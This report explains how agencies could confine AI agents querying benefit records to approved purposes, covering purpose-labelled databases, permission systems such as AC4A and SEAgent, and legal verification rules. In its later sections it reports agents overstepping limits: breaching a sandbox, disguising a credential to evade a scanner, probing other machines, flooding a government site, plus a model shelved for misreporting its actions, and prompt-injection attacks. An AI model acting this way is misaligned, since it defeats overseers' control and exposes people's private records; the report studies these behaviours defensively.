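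An official who signs such a certificate for an agent would have to know which model the agent had been running. If the vendor updates its hosted model without telling customers, she may not know. The agency can solve this by naming the model version in the agreement and having the gateway reject requests from any other version.

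## Enforcing purpose inside the database

In the wage-check policy, the gateway checks columns, people and dates, but it confirms only that the purpose entry is filled in. Since the early 2000s, database researchers have worked on a stronger check, in which data is labeled with its permitted purposes and the database compares them with the purpose of each query.

### Hippocratic databases

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002), a paper from IBM, proposed enforcing purpose inside the database and named the idea after the physicians' oath of confidentiality. It drew ten principles from privacy laws, including the Privacy Act. Two of them amount to purpose limitation: the database stores personal information with the purposes for which an organization collected it, and it runs only queries consistent with those purposes.

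Their paper outlines a design using the example of an online bookseller. Each customer record carries a list of purposes the customer has agreed to, and a separate table shows which columns each group of staff may read for each purpose. Every query is tagged with a purpose. Before running it, the database checks that the user may query for that purpose and that the purpose covers every column requested. While the query runs, the database hides any record whose list doesn't include that purpose. For example, a query for "recommendations" would skip a customer who agreed only to "purchase".

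After the query runs, the database compares the results with what that user normally retrieves. This comparison is meant to catch, for example, a customer-service employee who steals every customer's email address. The theft passes the earlier checks because the job requires email addresses, but it would stand out if customer-service queries together usually read fewer than 1,000 records a day.

Unlike a bookseller's customers, people who apply for benefits mostly cannot choose the purposes for which their data is used, so an agency would have to take its labels from the notice it gave when it collected the data and from its published routine uses. Even so, if Social Security's records had carried the purposes "benefits" and "work authorization", the database would have blocked SAVE's voter checks until someone changed the labels, and the agency would have had a record of who changed them.

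### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

The Hippocratic design treats purposes as a flat list. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges them in a tree, with general purposes at the top and more specific ones below. Each piece of data has a set of allowed intended purposes (AIP) and a set of prohibited intended purposes (PIP). The purpose of a query is its access purpose (AP).

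Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. In symbols, where a purpose counts as its own ancestor and its own descendant:

```
AIP↓ = all descendants of the purposes in AIP
PIP↕ = all descendants and all ancestors of the purposes in PIP

The query complies if and only if  AP ∈ AIP↓  and  AP ∉ PIP↕
```

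If a purpose falls in both sets, the prohibition takes precedence. It makes sense for prohibitions to extend upward, because a query for a broad purpose could serve any of the narrower purposes under it, including the prohibited one.

An invented tree for the wage-check example might look like this:

```
Government use
├── Benefits
│   ├── Earnings
│   │   ├── Compare wages
│   │   └── Confirm identity
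│   └── Fitness for work
├── Health insurance
└── Immigration enforcement
```

Suppose officials let staff use addresses to run the benefit program, but do not want them watching people's homes to see who is really ill. They label the data as follows:

| Data | Allowed | Prohibited | Purposes that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross wages | Earnings | None | Earnings, Compare wages, Confirm identity |
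| Address | Benefits | Fitness for work | Earnings, Compare wages, Confirm identity |
| Hospital dates | Health insurance | None | Health insurance |

For the address, AIP↓ contains Benefits and the four purposes below it, and PIP↕ contains Fitness for work, Benefits and Government use. An agent that gives its purpose as Confirm identity gets the address, but one that gives Benefits does not, even though Benefits is on the allowed list, because that purpose could include checking on someone's health. A query for immigration enforcement fails even without a prohibition, because nobody has allowed that purpose. Officials might still prohibit it so that a later, broader permission could not allow it.

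The rule therefore helps with the generality problem, since prohibiting one purpose also makes every broader purpose above it unusable for that data. But it depends entirely on the labels, so if officials allow Government use and prohibit nothing, every purpose complies.

A tree also gives each purpose only one parent, which does not always suit an agency's work. Recovering an overpayment could belong under Benefits or under a separate branch for debt collection, and the choice determines which permissions it inherits.

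### Rewriting the query

The compliance rule gives a yes or no for each piece of data. An agent may ask for three columns when its purpose covers only two, and refusing the whole query would stop legitimate work. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) instead proposes a system that rewrites the query before the database runs it. Its policies specify which data may go to which recipient for which purpose, and can add conditions. A nurse, for example, might see medical histories only for patients on the same floor. The system replaces each forbidden value with null, SQL's marker for a missing value. In the paper's tests, this added little processing time, and queries often ran faster because the added conditions narrowed the search.

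For the wage check, suppose the agent writes this query for the purpose Earnings:

```
SELECT w.ssn, w.gross_wages, t.address, h.admitted
FROM wages w
LEFT JOIN tax_addresses t ON t.ssn = w.ssn
LEFT JOIN health_claims h ON h.ssn = w.ssn
WHERE w.month = '2027-03'
```

The rewritten version could be:

```
SELECT w.ssn, w.gross_wages,
       CASE WHEN w.surname <> b.surname
            THEN t.address ELSE NULL END AS address,
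       NULL AS admitted
FROM wages w
JOIN benefit_rolls b ON b.ssn = w.ssn
LEFT JOIN tax_addresses t ON t.ssn = w.ssn
WHERE w.month = '2027-03'
```

The new join limits the results to people on the benefit rolls, and the CASE expression returns an address only if the surnames differ. The query no longer includes the health-claims file. If the system had blanked the dates but kept the join to that file, a woman with three hospital stays would have appeared on three rows, and the agent could have counted her stays.

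LeFevre and colleagues describe a similar leak. Someone searches for the names of patients with hepatitis. Bob has hepatitis and has agreed to release his name but not his illness. If the software runs the search first and then blanks the illness, Bob's name still appears in a list of hepatitis patients. Blanking the illness before the search keeps him off the list.

Masking cannot help when permitted data alone reveals the forbidden fact. If the wage file names a sick-pay insurer as the payer, the agent can infer that the worker was on sick leave without seeing the hospital dates. LeFevre and colleagues leave it to other tools to prevent this kind of inference.

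One remedy is to return less data. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that policy engines generally return whatever a requester may see, rather than the least that the request needs. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested analyzing how much detail queries use. If staff only ever ask whether someone has children, the database can store a yes or no instead of a number. By the same reasoning, the database could compare wages with declared income and return only whether the wages were higher, without showing the agent the payer or the amount.

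Nulls can also cause errors. An agent may report that a person has no address on file when the address was withheld, or treat withheld wages as zero. A separate marker for "withheld" would prevent this, but if the database withholds the value for only some people, the marker can reveal something about them. When the policy hides the whole column from the agent, the marker reveals nothing about any individual, so there is little reason not to use it.

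### When the stated purpose is false

These checks all work only if the purpose attached to a query is true. In Byun and colleagues' system, users state their own purpose, and the software confirms that their role permits it. The permission can also depend on conditions, such as a particular assignment and the hours between 9 and 5. But a user whose role permits a purpose can still claim it falsely, as the supervisor who wants her ex-husband's wages would do by entering Earnings.

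An agent makes this worse if it can choose the purpose label. When the database refuses a query under one purpose, an agent trying to finish its task may well resubmit it under another. The obvious fix is to take that choice away from the agent. LeFevre and colleagues infer the purpose from the application that sends the query, and Zhu and Wang derive permissions from the user's authenticated request. Either method would stop the agent from relabeling its queries, but neither would expose the supervisor.

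The Hippocratic design's check for unusual queries might expose her, because an agent that normally looks up everyone's wages together would stand out if it looked up one man's. But the queries of an agent that writes its own vary more than those of a customer-service department, so the check would probably raise more false alarms.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Another approach is to check whether the agent's actions make sense for the purpose it claims. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, use the example of a hospital physician who X-rays a patient and then sends the record to a private practice he owns for a further test. He is allowed to send it only for treatment, but he also profits from the test.

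"Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies" argues that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The action does not have to succeed, because medical tests can fail, or be the only option, since an MRI scan might have worked equally well. But it must not be redundant. If an X-ray already shows what is wrong and a second opinion would not improve the diagnosis, sending a patient's record for a second opinion is not for treatment.

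Their formal model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent choices with uncertain results. It has five parts, ⟨S, A, t, r, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- t gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- r(s, a) scores how well action a in state s serves the purpose.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

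The best plan maximizes the expected total reward, Σ γⁱrᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward at step i. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with actions that add nothing to the total.

In their example, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90 percent of the time, and a diagnosis scores 12. If the X-ray is enough but the physician sends the record anyway, the diagnosis comes one step later and its score is discounted by a factor of γ. No best plan for treatment includes that step, so the auditor can conclude from the log that he broke the rule. If the X-ray was not enough, sending the record is the best plan for treatment, but someone seeking profit would also send it, so the auditor cannot tell which motive he had.

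An auditor would therefore model the available choices, work out everything someone pursuing the permitted purpose might have done, and compare that with the log. If the log matches none of these possibilities, there was a violation. A match is much weaker evidence of compliance, which Tschantz and colleagues consider practically impossible to prove.

Suppose the wage check needs an address only to determine whose wages a record shows. If the surnames match, opening the tax-address file is unnecessary, and the log shows a violation. If the surnames differ, opening the file fits the purpose. Unfortunately, the supervisor's query also fits the purpose, because looking up a recipient's wages is a sensible step in checking his earnings.

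Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people online to see whether they understand purpose in this way, and analyzed 187 responses. Participants read about a hospital worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 percent said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned to save money but the patient was successfully treated, 71 percent said the worker had not obeyed the rule and 24 percent said the worker had. Most people therefore judged the plan rather than the result. However, the scenarios stated the worker's plan outright, which may have prompted people to think about it.

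The model also applies to access that someone wants just in case. In one simulation, a physician could either read the record of a patient he might treat one day or study general medical literature. When the chance of seeing a given patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record counted as treatment only if it would improve that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. This supports Judge Cote's view that a possible future need is not enough to justify access, at least when the need is unlikely.

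### Auditing an agent's plan

An AI agent leaves more evidence of its plan than a physician does, because the agency can keep the agent's instructions, its queries, the rows it received and any reasoning it wrote down. But the written reasoning may omit what led to a query, so an auditor should not accept it as proof of purpose.

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) gives two definitions of compliance. The "cognitive" definition requires an agent to plan without the forbidden information, while the "behaviorist" definition requires only that it act as if it had done so. The paper's audit uses the behaviorist definition because an auditor cannot inspect anyone's thinking.

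In one example, an advertising network may look up a visitor's record but may not use the visitor's gender to choose an ad. One ad scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. If half the visitors are women, the first two ads each average 6, so a network that ignored gender would choose the third. If the network shows the first ad to women and the second to men, it is using gender.

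An auditor can test whether a software agent's results depended on a field it should have ignored. For the wage-check agent, the auditor could blank the field, run the agent again on the same cases and see whether it flags different people. This would take many runs, because an agent's output varies. The test would show only whether the field affected the result, not whether the agent had a good reason to retrieve it.

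The planning model fits agents less well. It assumes that the audited party plans perfectly, which Tschantz and colleagues admit is unrealistic for people. Agents also take pointless steps, so a redundant query may be a mistake rather than misuse. The difference matters more for discipline than for privacy, since an agency should want to know about needless reading of addresses whatever the cause.

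Building the model is the greater difficulty. In the 2012 experiments, an audit with 16,250 states took about 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop, and an agent that writes its own queries across four databases could reach far more states. An auditor would probably have to limit the model to a few important choices, such as when to open the tax-address file.

*Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, 2009) offers a simpler alternative, which ties a purpose to approved sequences of steps. For the wage check, one sequence might be to look up the wages, compare the surnames and, if they differ, look up the address. Software can check whether the agent is following an approved sequence while it works. But as Tschantz and colleagues object, someone still has to decide which sequences serve the purpose.

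### Permitted queries that add up

Like the gateway, the compliance rule checks each query separately, so a series of permitted queries can still reveal something forbidden. Twelve monthly wage lookups, all for the purpose Earnings, might show that a man stopped work in May and returned on half pay in August, which suggests the illness recorded in the health-claims file.

Totals can reveal individual data in the same way. If the agent requests total wages at a small firm, then the total without one employee, the difference is that employee's pay. Agrawal and colleagues review older defenses from research on statistical databases, such as limiting how much successive queries overlap, keeping a record of every answered query, and adding noise to the results. The overlap limit could block the second query. Noise would be acceptable in a statistical report, but a decision about someone's benefits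 needs the exact wage.

Agents add a further problem because they can keep what they have read. *MAP* (2026), a paper on the servers that connect agents to databases, cites an attack called FragFuse, which gets around access control by splitting a query into fragments and combining them through the agent's memory. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the available defenses and finds that only information-flow control, in which labels travel with data as software combines it, covers both leaks from combined data and inference across sessions. A purpose label therefore needs to stay attached to a row's data after it leaves the database.

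### The cost of labels and what databases check today

Purpose labels take fairly little storage and computation. Agrawal and colleagues note that a database with fewer than 32 purposes can give each one a single bit and check a record's permissions in one quick operation. Byun and colleagues save work by letting labels pass down from a table to its rows. They distinguish strong labels, which nothing lower down can override, from weak ones, which allow exceptions. An agency could use a strong label to prohibit using any of the tax-address file for immigration enforcement, and still adjust other permissions record by record.

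Deciding what the labels should be takes much more work. For the new TANF routine use, HHS would have had to place "program integrity" on the tree, choose which fields it covered, and decide whether to relabel records it already held. The notice included none of these decisions. The Hippocratic design includes a tool that would reduce the upkeep by finding unused permissions so that officials can remove them.

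Existing products offer part of this. Oracle's Virtual Private Database adds conditions to queries so that each user sees only certain rows. LeFevre and colleagues described it in 2004, and *MAP* cites Oracle's 2025 documentation for it. An agency could use such a filter to check purpose if its application supplied a trusted purpose with each query, though hiding individual values would take more work. It is unclear how many agencies use filters this way.

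Newer research also adds controls to the model. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies a policy while the model writes SQL, by restricting which words the model can produce next. This could keep a forbidden column out of the query, but an agency would still need the check in the database because people and other programs can send queries too.

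Many agents appear to have neither kind of control. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a survey that found that the great majority of agents built to work with data lack explicit trust or safety mechanisms. An agency that buys one should therefore expect to supply the purpose checks itself.

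## Holding the agent to its task

The easiest purpose check to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not open health claims unless the task requires it". This influences the agent, but it is only part of the text the model reads before it writes its next query. If the model writes a forbidden query anyway, the credentials still work and the database still returns the records. Blocking that query requires a control outside the model that works whatever the model writes.

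### How agents depart from their instructions

An agent can misread a task without anyone trying to mislead it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find room on her calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. In the wage check, an agent could read "find recipients with unreported wages" as a request to find out why the recipients did not report their wages, which would lead it to hospital records.

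An agent can also follow instructions from the wrong source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed the instructions in the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody had planted those instructions to trick it. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, although training improved this. Checking 100,000 recipients could require a very long run.

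Some agents have gone well beyond their tasks on government websites. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the data was public, that OpenAI found no use of the Commission's credentials, and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

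Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported a more troubling case. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site and made a crude attempt to get around its filters. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its systems. The requests match a question about school counselors and bullying in four states from a public test of web research, so the agents had probably been asked only to look up statistics. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

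None of these agents is known to have reached private records, so the incidents are evidence of how agents behave, not of harm to people whose records the government holds. But an agent with valid credentials for a health-claims file would have no filter to get around, so the same persistence would look like ordinary use.

More capable models do not necessarily keep to their tasks better. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Yet people had expected it to handle tasks without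 human help much better (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This is only one model, but an agency cannot assume that its vendor's next version will keep to its task better, or rely on the agent's own account of which files it opened.

Finally, outsiders can plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and a benefits agency takes in text from strangers every day, in letters, forms and employers' reports. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded 39 percent of the time overall, and 84 percent in tasks that used workplace chat.

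### Permissions that last for one request

One response is to give the agent only the permissions that its current request justifies. The certificates that Zhu and Wang propose work in five steps:

1. A gateway takes the user's own authenticated message.
2. A set of rules, a model or a combination of the two turns the message into a certificate. This lists the permitted kinds of action (such as read, create or export), the records and dates covered, the largest permitted effect, a confidence score and an expiry time.
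3. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate does not cover.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the details of the call and its likely effect with the certificate.
5. The gateway then refuses the call, asks the user to clarify, saves a draft for review, asks for confirmation or runs the call.

For example, if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call that would enter 2,350 should fail at the fourth step. The paper's sample certificate lasts five minutes.

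The organization therefore writes the policy's standing permissions, and whatever produces the certificate narrows them for each request. For a March wage check, a good certificate would let the agent read only current recipients' March wages. If a caseworker instead asked why one woman had not reported her wages, the certificate might well allow access to her hospital dates, so the standing permissions still have to exclude them.

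Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times on each of three open-weight models, for a total of 306 trials. Of these, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request, and 40 of the 198 ended in the unsafe drafts already mentioned. In 24 of the 40, the agent asked for a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description let a deletion pass as the creation of a record.

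Much useful work was lost. Of the 108 legitimate trials, none finished outright and 36 ended as drafts waiting for a person. Another 67 failed because the model had written a malformed call, so most of the loss came from model errors rather than from the gateway refusing too much. When Zhu and Wang rescored the runs under a tighter procedure, which they designed after seeing the failures, the number of useful drafts fell from 36 to 15.

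The system completed no unsafe actions, but this is weak evidence that the certificates work, because they were added to an existing system that already turns risky changes into drafts. Zhu and Wang did not run the models on that system alone. In a separate test without language models, the existing system also completed no unsafe actions by itself.

Drafts also offer little protection when an agent mainly reads. A supervisor can reject a draft payment before any money moves, but can't undo an agent's reading of a woman's hospital dates. Zhu and Wang's examples of legitimate tasks in these results create, change, delete or export records, so the figures are weak evidence of how well certificates would confine a wage check.

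### Permissions attached to the records

AC4A, a system that Sharma and Grossman built at the University of Washington, attaches permissions to data instead of to requests. Each application arranges its data as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission allows one action on one branch of the tree and everything below it, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. The agent starts with no permissions.

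When the agent calls an application, AC4A intercepts the call. A function that the application's developers wrote uses the call's details to work out which permissions the call needs. A second function subtracts the permissions the agent already has, and AC4A refuses the call if any remain.

Responsibility for the policy is again divided between developers, who decide which permissions each call needs, and users, who decide which ones to grant. Sharma and Grossman note that in an organization, supervisors or the legal department could grant the permissions instead.

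Two demonstrations tested AC4A, one with a tic-tac-toe game and the other with a flight booking that used Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the second, the user let the agent read her calendar for June. AC4A blocked the agent from seeing July, and from adding an event in June because it had permission only to read. Later, AC4A let the agent book a flight the user had approved but withheld her credit card until she approved access to that too. The same permissions worked on web pages, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the screen before the agent saw them.

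These demonstrations show that the checks can work on real applications. They don't include a rate of successful attacks or a count of ordinary tasks that failed, so nobody can yet compare AC4A with the certificates on security or on how much it disrupts ordinary tasks.

AC4A's main weakness is the translation from calls to permissions, which relies on a function written by developers. If that function reports that a call needs only January's data when the call reads through mid-February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit and allow access to the extra two weeks. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these translations the system's most significant practical limitation.

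An agent that writes its own SQL makes the translation much harder. The function would have to work out which people, months and files each query touches, including files reached through a join. An agency could instead offer a few fixed calls, such as "get wages for these people in this month", and let the agent choose which to use and in what order. The agent would then be unable to run some queries that nobody had foreseen. If the agency kept free-form SQL, it could follow Sharma and Grossman's advice for unmapped calls and require permissions so broad that AC4A would normally refuse any query the function could not interpret.

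### The wage check from task to answer

Suppose the benefits agency runs the wage check for March 2027 through AC4A with fixed calls. Before the agent starts, an official grants three permissions, in which the question mark stands for everyone on the list:

```
Recipients(current)::Person(?)    read
Wages(2027-03)::Person(?)         read
Cases(2027-03)::Person(?)         create
```

The run might then go as follows.

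1. Staff tell the agent to find recipients with unreported wages in March. It asks for the current recipients and their declared income. The first permission covers this, so the call runs.
2. The agent asks for the same people's March wages. The second permission covers this call, and the agent compares the two sets of figures.
3. One Social Security number appears under two surnames. The agent asks for the tax address and AC4A refuses, because no permission covers it. A small program written by the agency confirms that the surnames differ and grants permission to read that one person's address. The agent tries again and finds that both names belong to the same woman.
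4. Another woman has March wages but told the agency that she was too ill to work that month. The agent asks for her hospital dates. The developers' function translates the call into `HealthClaims(her number), read`. Subtracting the agent's permissions leaves that requirement untouched, so AC4A refuses the call before it reaches the database.
5. The agent records the second woman's declared and actual wages in the case system, which the third permission allows. An official now has the answer to the wage question, and nobody has looked into her illness.

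At the fourth step, AC4A blocks access to the health-claims file, whatever the agent's reasons for requesting it. It would block a conscientious investigator, a confused model and an attacker's planted instruction in the same way.

The third step needs the small program because AC4A's permissions cannot yet contain conditions. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a limit on purchases over $200, which would need a separate branch of the tree. The program should also withdraw each address permission after use, since AC4A keeps permissions active until someone removes them.

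A setting determines what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask the user for permission, look for a way to work without the data, or have a model infer the missing permission and wait for a person to approve it. In a fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO", the system grants whatever permission the model infers. They say this is not secure, and in the wage check it would open the hospital records at the fourth step. Approval by a person is better, but an official who sees dozens of such requests a day may start approving them without reading them. The agency would do best to make permission for health claims impossible to grant in this task. Leaving the claims file out of the agent's credentials would also guard against a mistake in the translation.

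### Where the data goes afterwards

AC4A let the agent read an address in the third step and write to the case system in the fifth. Those permissions don't stop the agent from copying the address into the case notes, where people who don't need it could see it.

Zhu and Wang acknowledge the same limit in their own system. They write that a certificate supports a decision about one action and is "not proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose". In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the more general point that reading a record, sending it to an outside service, sharing it with another agent and releasing the final result each need separate authorization.

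Information-flow control deals with this by tracking the data. Sharma and Grossman describe two such systems from 2025. CaMeL uses two language models and tracks untrusted data so that the data cannot control what the agent does. FIDES labels all the data an agent processes for confidentiality and trustworthiness, and can hide labeled values from the model.

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' system, combines flow tracking with mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies regardless of what the agent decides. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive that operation is. They also label whether its results are personal and whether they are trustworthy. As the agent works, a program builds a graph of the tools the agent has called and the information passed between them. Before each new call, the program checks whether a path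 in the graph matches a rule, then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

One of their rules stops an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. A benefits agency could adapt it to web searches:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:web_search
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL"
```

With this rule, an agent that had opened the wage file could no longer type a recipient's name and employer into a search engine.

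Ji and colleagues tested four rules on two benchmarks of planted instructions. No attack succeeded on either benchmark. Against the unprotected agent, 39 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and between 7 and 80 percent, depending on the type of attack, succeeded on the other benchmark. They report that SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent and raised few false alarms in most scenarios. On this evidence, SEAgent balances security and usefulness much better than the other two systems.

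SEAgent would probably work less well in a benefits office. The security test assumed correct labels, which a model had proposed and people had corrected. Ji and colleagues also wrote the four rules to stop the kinds of attack they were testing. More importantly, they assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to, and OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. A trusted agent that opened a woman's hospital records to be thorough would break none of the four rules, so the agency would have to write another to stop it, whereas AC4A would refuse access without such a rule.

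The rules could also block too much. One of them prevents an agent from making moderately or highly sensitive changes after it has read untrusted outside material. The IRS's planned fraud agent would read taxpayers' replies and then build a case from them, so this rule could constantly block it. The IRS could label the replies as trusted or the case file as low-sensitivity, but either label would weaken the protection. A low false-alarm rate on a benchmark may not carry over to an office that mainly reads letters from the public.

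SEAgent's graph also records only which tools have passed information to the agent, not which facts the agent later used. If a rule barred the agent from writing to the case system after opening a tax address, the first address it opened would stop it from recording anyone else's wages. Labels on individual pieces of data, as in FIDES, should help.

A simpler remedy is to keep less in the agent's memory. SEAgent clears the agent's working text and the graph after each request, then restores only the earlier entries that a separate model selects as relevant. The benefits agency could treat each recipient as a separate request and restore nothing. An address would then affect only one case, and the agent would never hold two people's records at once. But the agent would miss patterns that cross cases, such as 200 recipients with exactly the same pay. A program without a language model could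 look for such patterns, but only if someone had thought of them in advance.

### Fixed checks and model judges

In AC4A's stricter modes and in SEAgent, a program decides by applying rules that people can read. Other systems ask a language model whether a step suits the task. Zhou and Zhang describe one, Task Shield, that checks whether each action contributes to what the user asked for. They point out that this tests relevance and does not authorize anything. For example, the ill woman's hospital dates are relevant to whether she told the truth, so a model might well approve the lookup even though the agency never decided to open that file.

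Many designs combine the two. In Conseca, which Sharma and Grossman describe, a model writes a policy for each task using only trusted information, and a program then enforces it. Zhu and Wang's certificates can work the same way. To test how well models do the first step, Zhu and Wang gave each one 55 invented requests. The model had to identify the kind of action, the exact records and whether a person should review it.

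| Model | Correct kind of action | Correct records | High-risk requests wrongly marked for immediate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% | 0% |

The models were much better at recognizing whether a request was to read or delete records than at identifying which records it covered. The records are usually what matters for purpose limitation. A certificate that correctly specifies "read" but omits the month and the people could open the entire wage file. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at identifying records and by far the worst at recognizing risk, so a good score on one part is weak evidence of a good score on the others. All three are older open-weight models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

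In a companion test of 54 attack tasks per model, the models proposed unsafe calls in 50 to 93 percent of tasks when every tool was visible. Hiding unnecessary tools reduced this to between 44 and 70 percent. With a fixed check added, the system accepted none of the unsafe calls. Yet the 40 unsafe drafts in the full trials also passed a fixed check, because a model had written the certificates and the limits the check applied were too loose.

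Ji and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing SEAgent against IsolateGPT, an earlier system in which one model plans the work and assigns parts of it to other models, each confined to its own tool. Attacks that tampered with a database the system consulted succeeded against IsolateGPT's planning model in 43 to 55 percent of cases, depending on the type of harm, while SEAgent stopped all of them. IsolateGPT also completed up to 34 percent fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and wrongly blocked up to 20 percent of tasks that needed several tools. Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent with rules aimed at these attacks, so the gap is probably smaller in general. But the weakness they identify is real, because hostile text that can mislead an agent can also mislead a model that supervises it.

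There is still a good argument for evaluating an agent's whole run. In another incident OpenAI describes, a security scanner blocked its long-running model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognize it. Checks on single actions can miss such a plan because each step may look harmless. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows everything the agent does, looks for signs that it is evading a limit, and can pause the work until a person reviews it.

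When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines, both without a good reason. That may be minor in a research lab, but the equivalent in a benefits agency would be opening people's files without a good reason, which purpose limitation forbids. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

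Fixed checks and model judges fail in different ways. A fixed check repeats the same mistake every time, so an agency can find the bad rule and correct it. But it can't detect a supervisor looking up her ex-husband's wages with an ordinary query. A model judge that had read her instructions to the agent might flag that she named one man and gave no reason. It might also miss this or accept an invented reason, and on another day it might flag an honest caseworker.

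The best arrangement is probably to have a program control which records the agent can reach, and to let a model only pause the work or narrow that access, as with Zhu and Wang's certificates. The agent is then confined to the files officials approved even if the model misses something. An official still has to check any false alarms, and short-staffed agencies have little time to spare for that.

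## Independent verification and notice before adverse action

An agent that opens only the files it should can still misinterpret them. It might wrongly flag a woman who earned nothing in March, and the benefits agency might then cut her payments. The Computer Matching Act requires several steps between a match and any adverse action, which means denying, cutting, suspending or ending someone's benefit, or taking a comparable step against them.

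### The steps in section 552a(p)

Under section 552a(p) of the U.S. Code, no agency in a matching program may take adverse action because of the match until three conditions hold:

1. The agency has independently verified the information, or a data integrity board has waived that requirement.
2. The person has received a notice that states the agency's findings and tells her she can contest them.
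3. Her time to respond has run out. The benefit program's own statute or regulations can set this period. Otherwise it is 30 days from the day the agency mails the notice or delivers it in some other way.

To verify a match, the agency must investigate and confirm the specific facts behind its action. For income, these are the amount, whether the person actually had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. A wage record can be wrong about any of these. An employer might type $900 instead of $90, a stranger might be working under the person's Social Security number, or the employer might enter February's pay under March.

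Applicants get less protection than people who already receive benefits. The section prohibits only a "final" denial, so an agency can leave an application undecided while it checks, and the applicant goes without benefits until it finishes. An agency can also act early if waiting might endanger public health or safety, but unreported wages probably wouldn't do that.

The agency that holds the wage file must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the benefits agency is skipping these steps or breaching the matching agreement. Agencies that use the Do Not Pay waiver must still verify matches and send notices, as Vought confirms in his memo.

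A House committee explained the reason for verification in a 1990 report, which Ortiz quotes. It wrote that nobody should lose a benefit simply because a match produced a "raw hit" on their name, and that there could be "no general presumption" that information from a computer is correct. It also did not want computers to affect people's rights "without human involvement".

The statute requires "the agency" to verify the information but does not say that a human must do it, so an agency could argue that its software may. The committee's explanation is strong evidence against that reading, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* (2022) describes verification as a matter of "manual investigative processes".

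### When a board can waive verification

The 1988 version of the law did not allow agencies to waive verification and gave everyone 30 days to respond. This caused problems for food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare, which already had their own procedures, some with shorter deadlines. Proposed guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (1991) explains that the 30-day wait made agencies overpay some people they had already found ineligible. States also had no independent way to verify benefit figures from the Social Security Administration. Congress therefore amended the law in 1990 to allow other response periods and to let data integrity boards waive verification in some cases.

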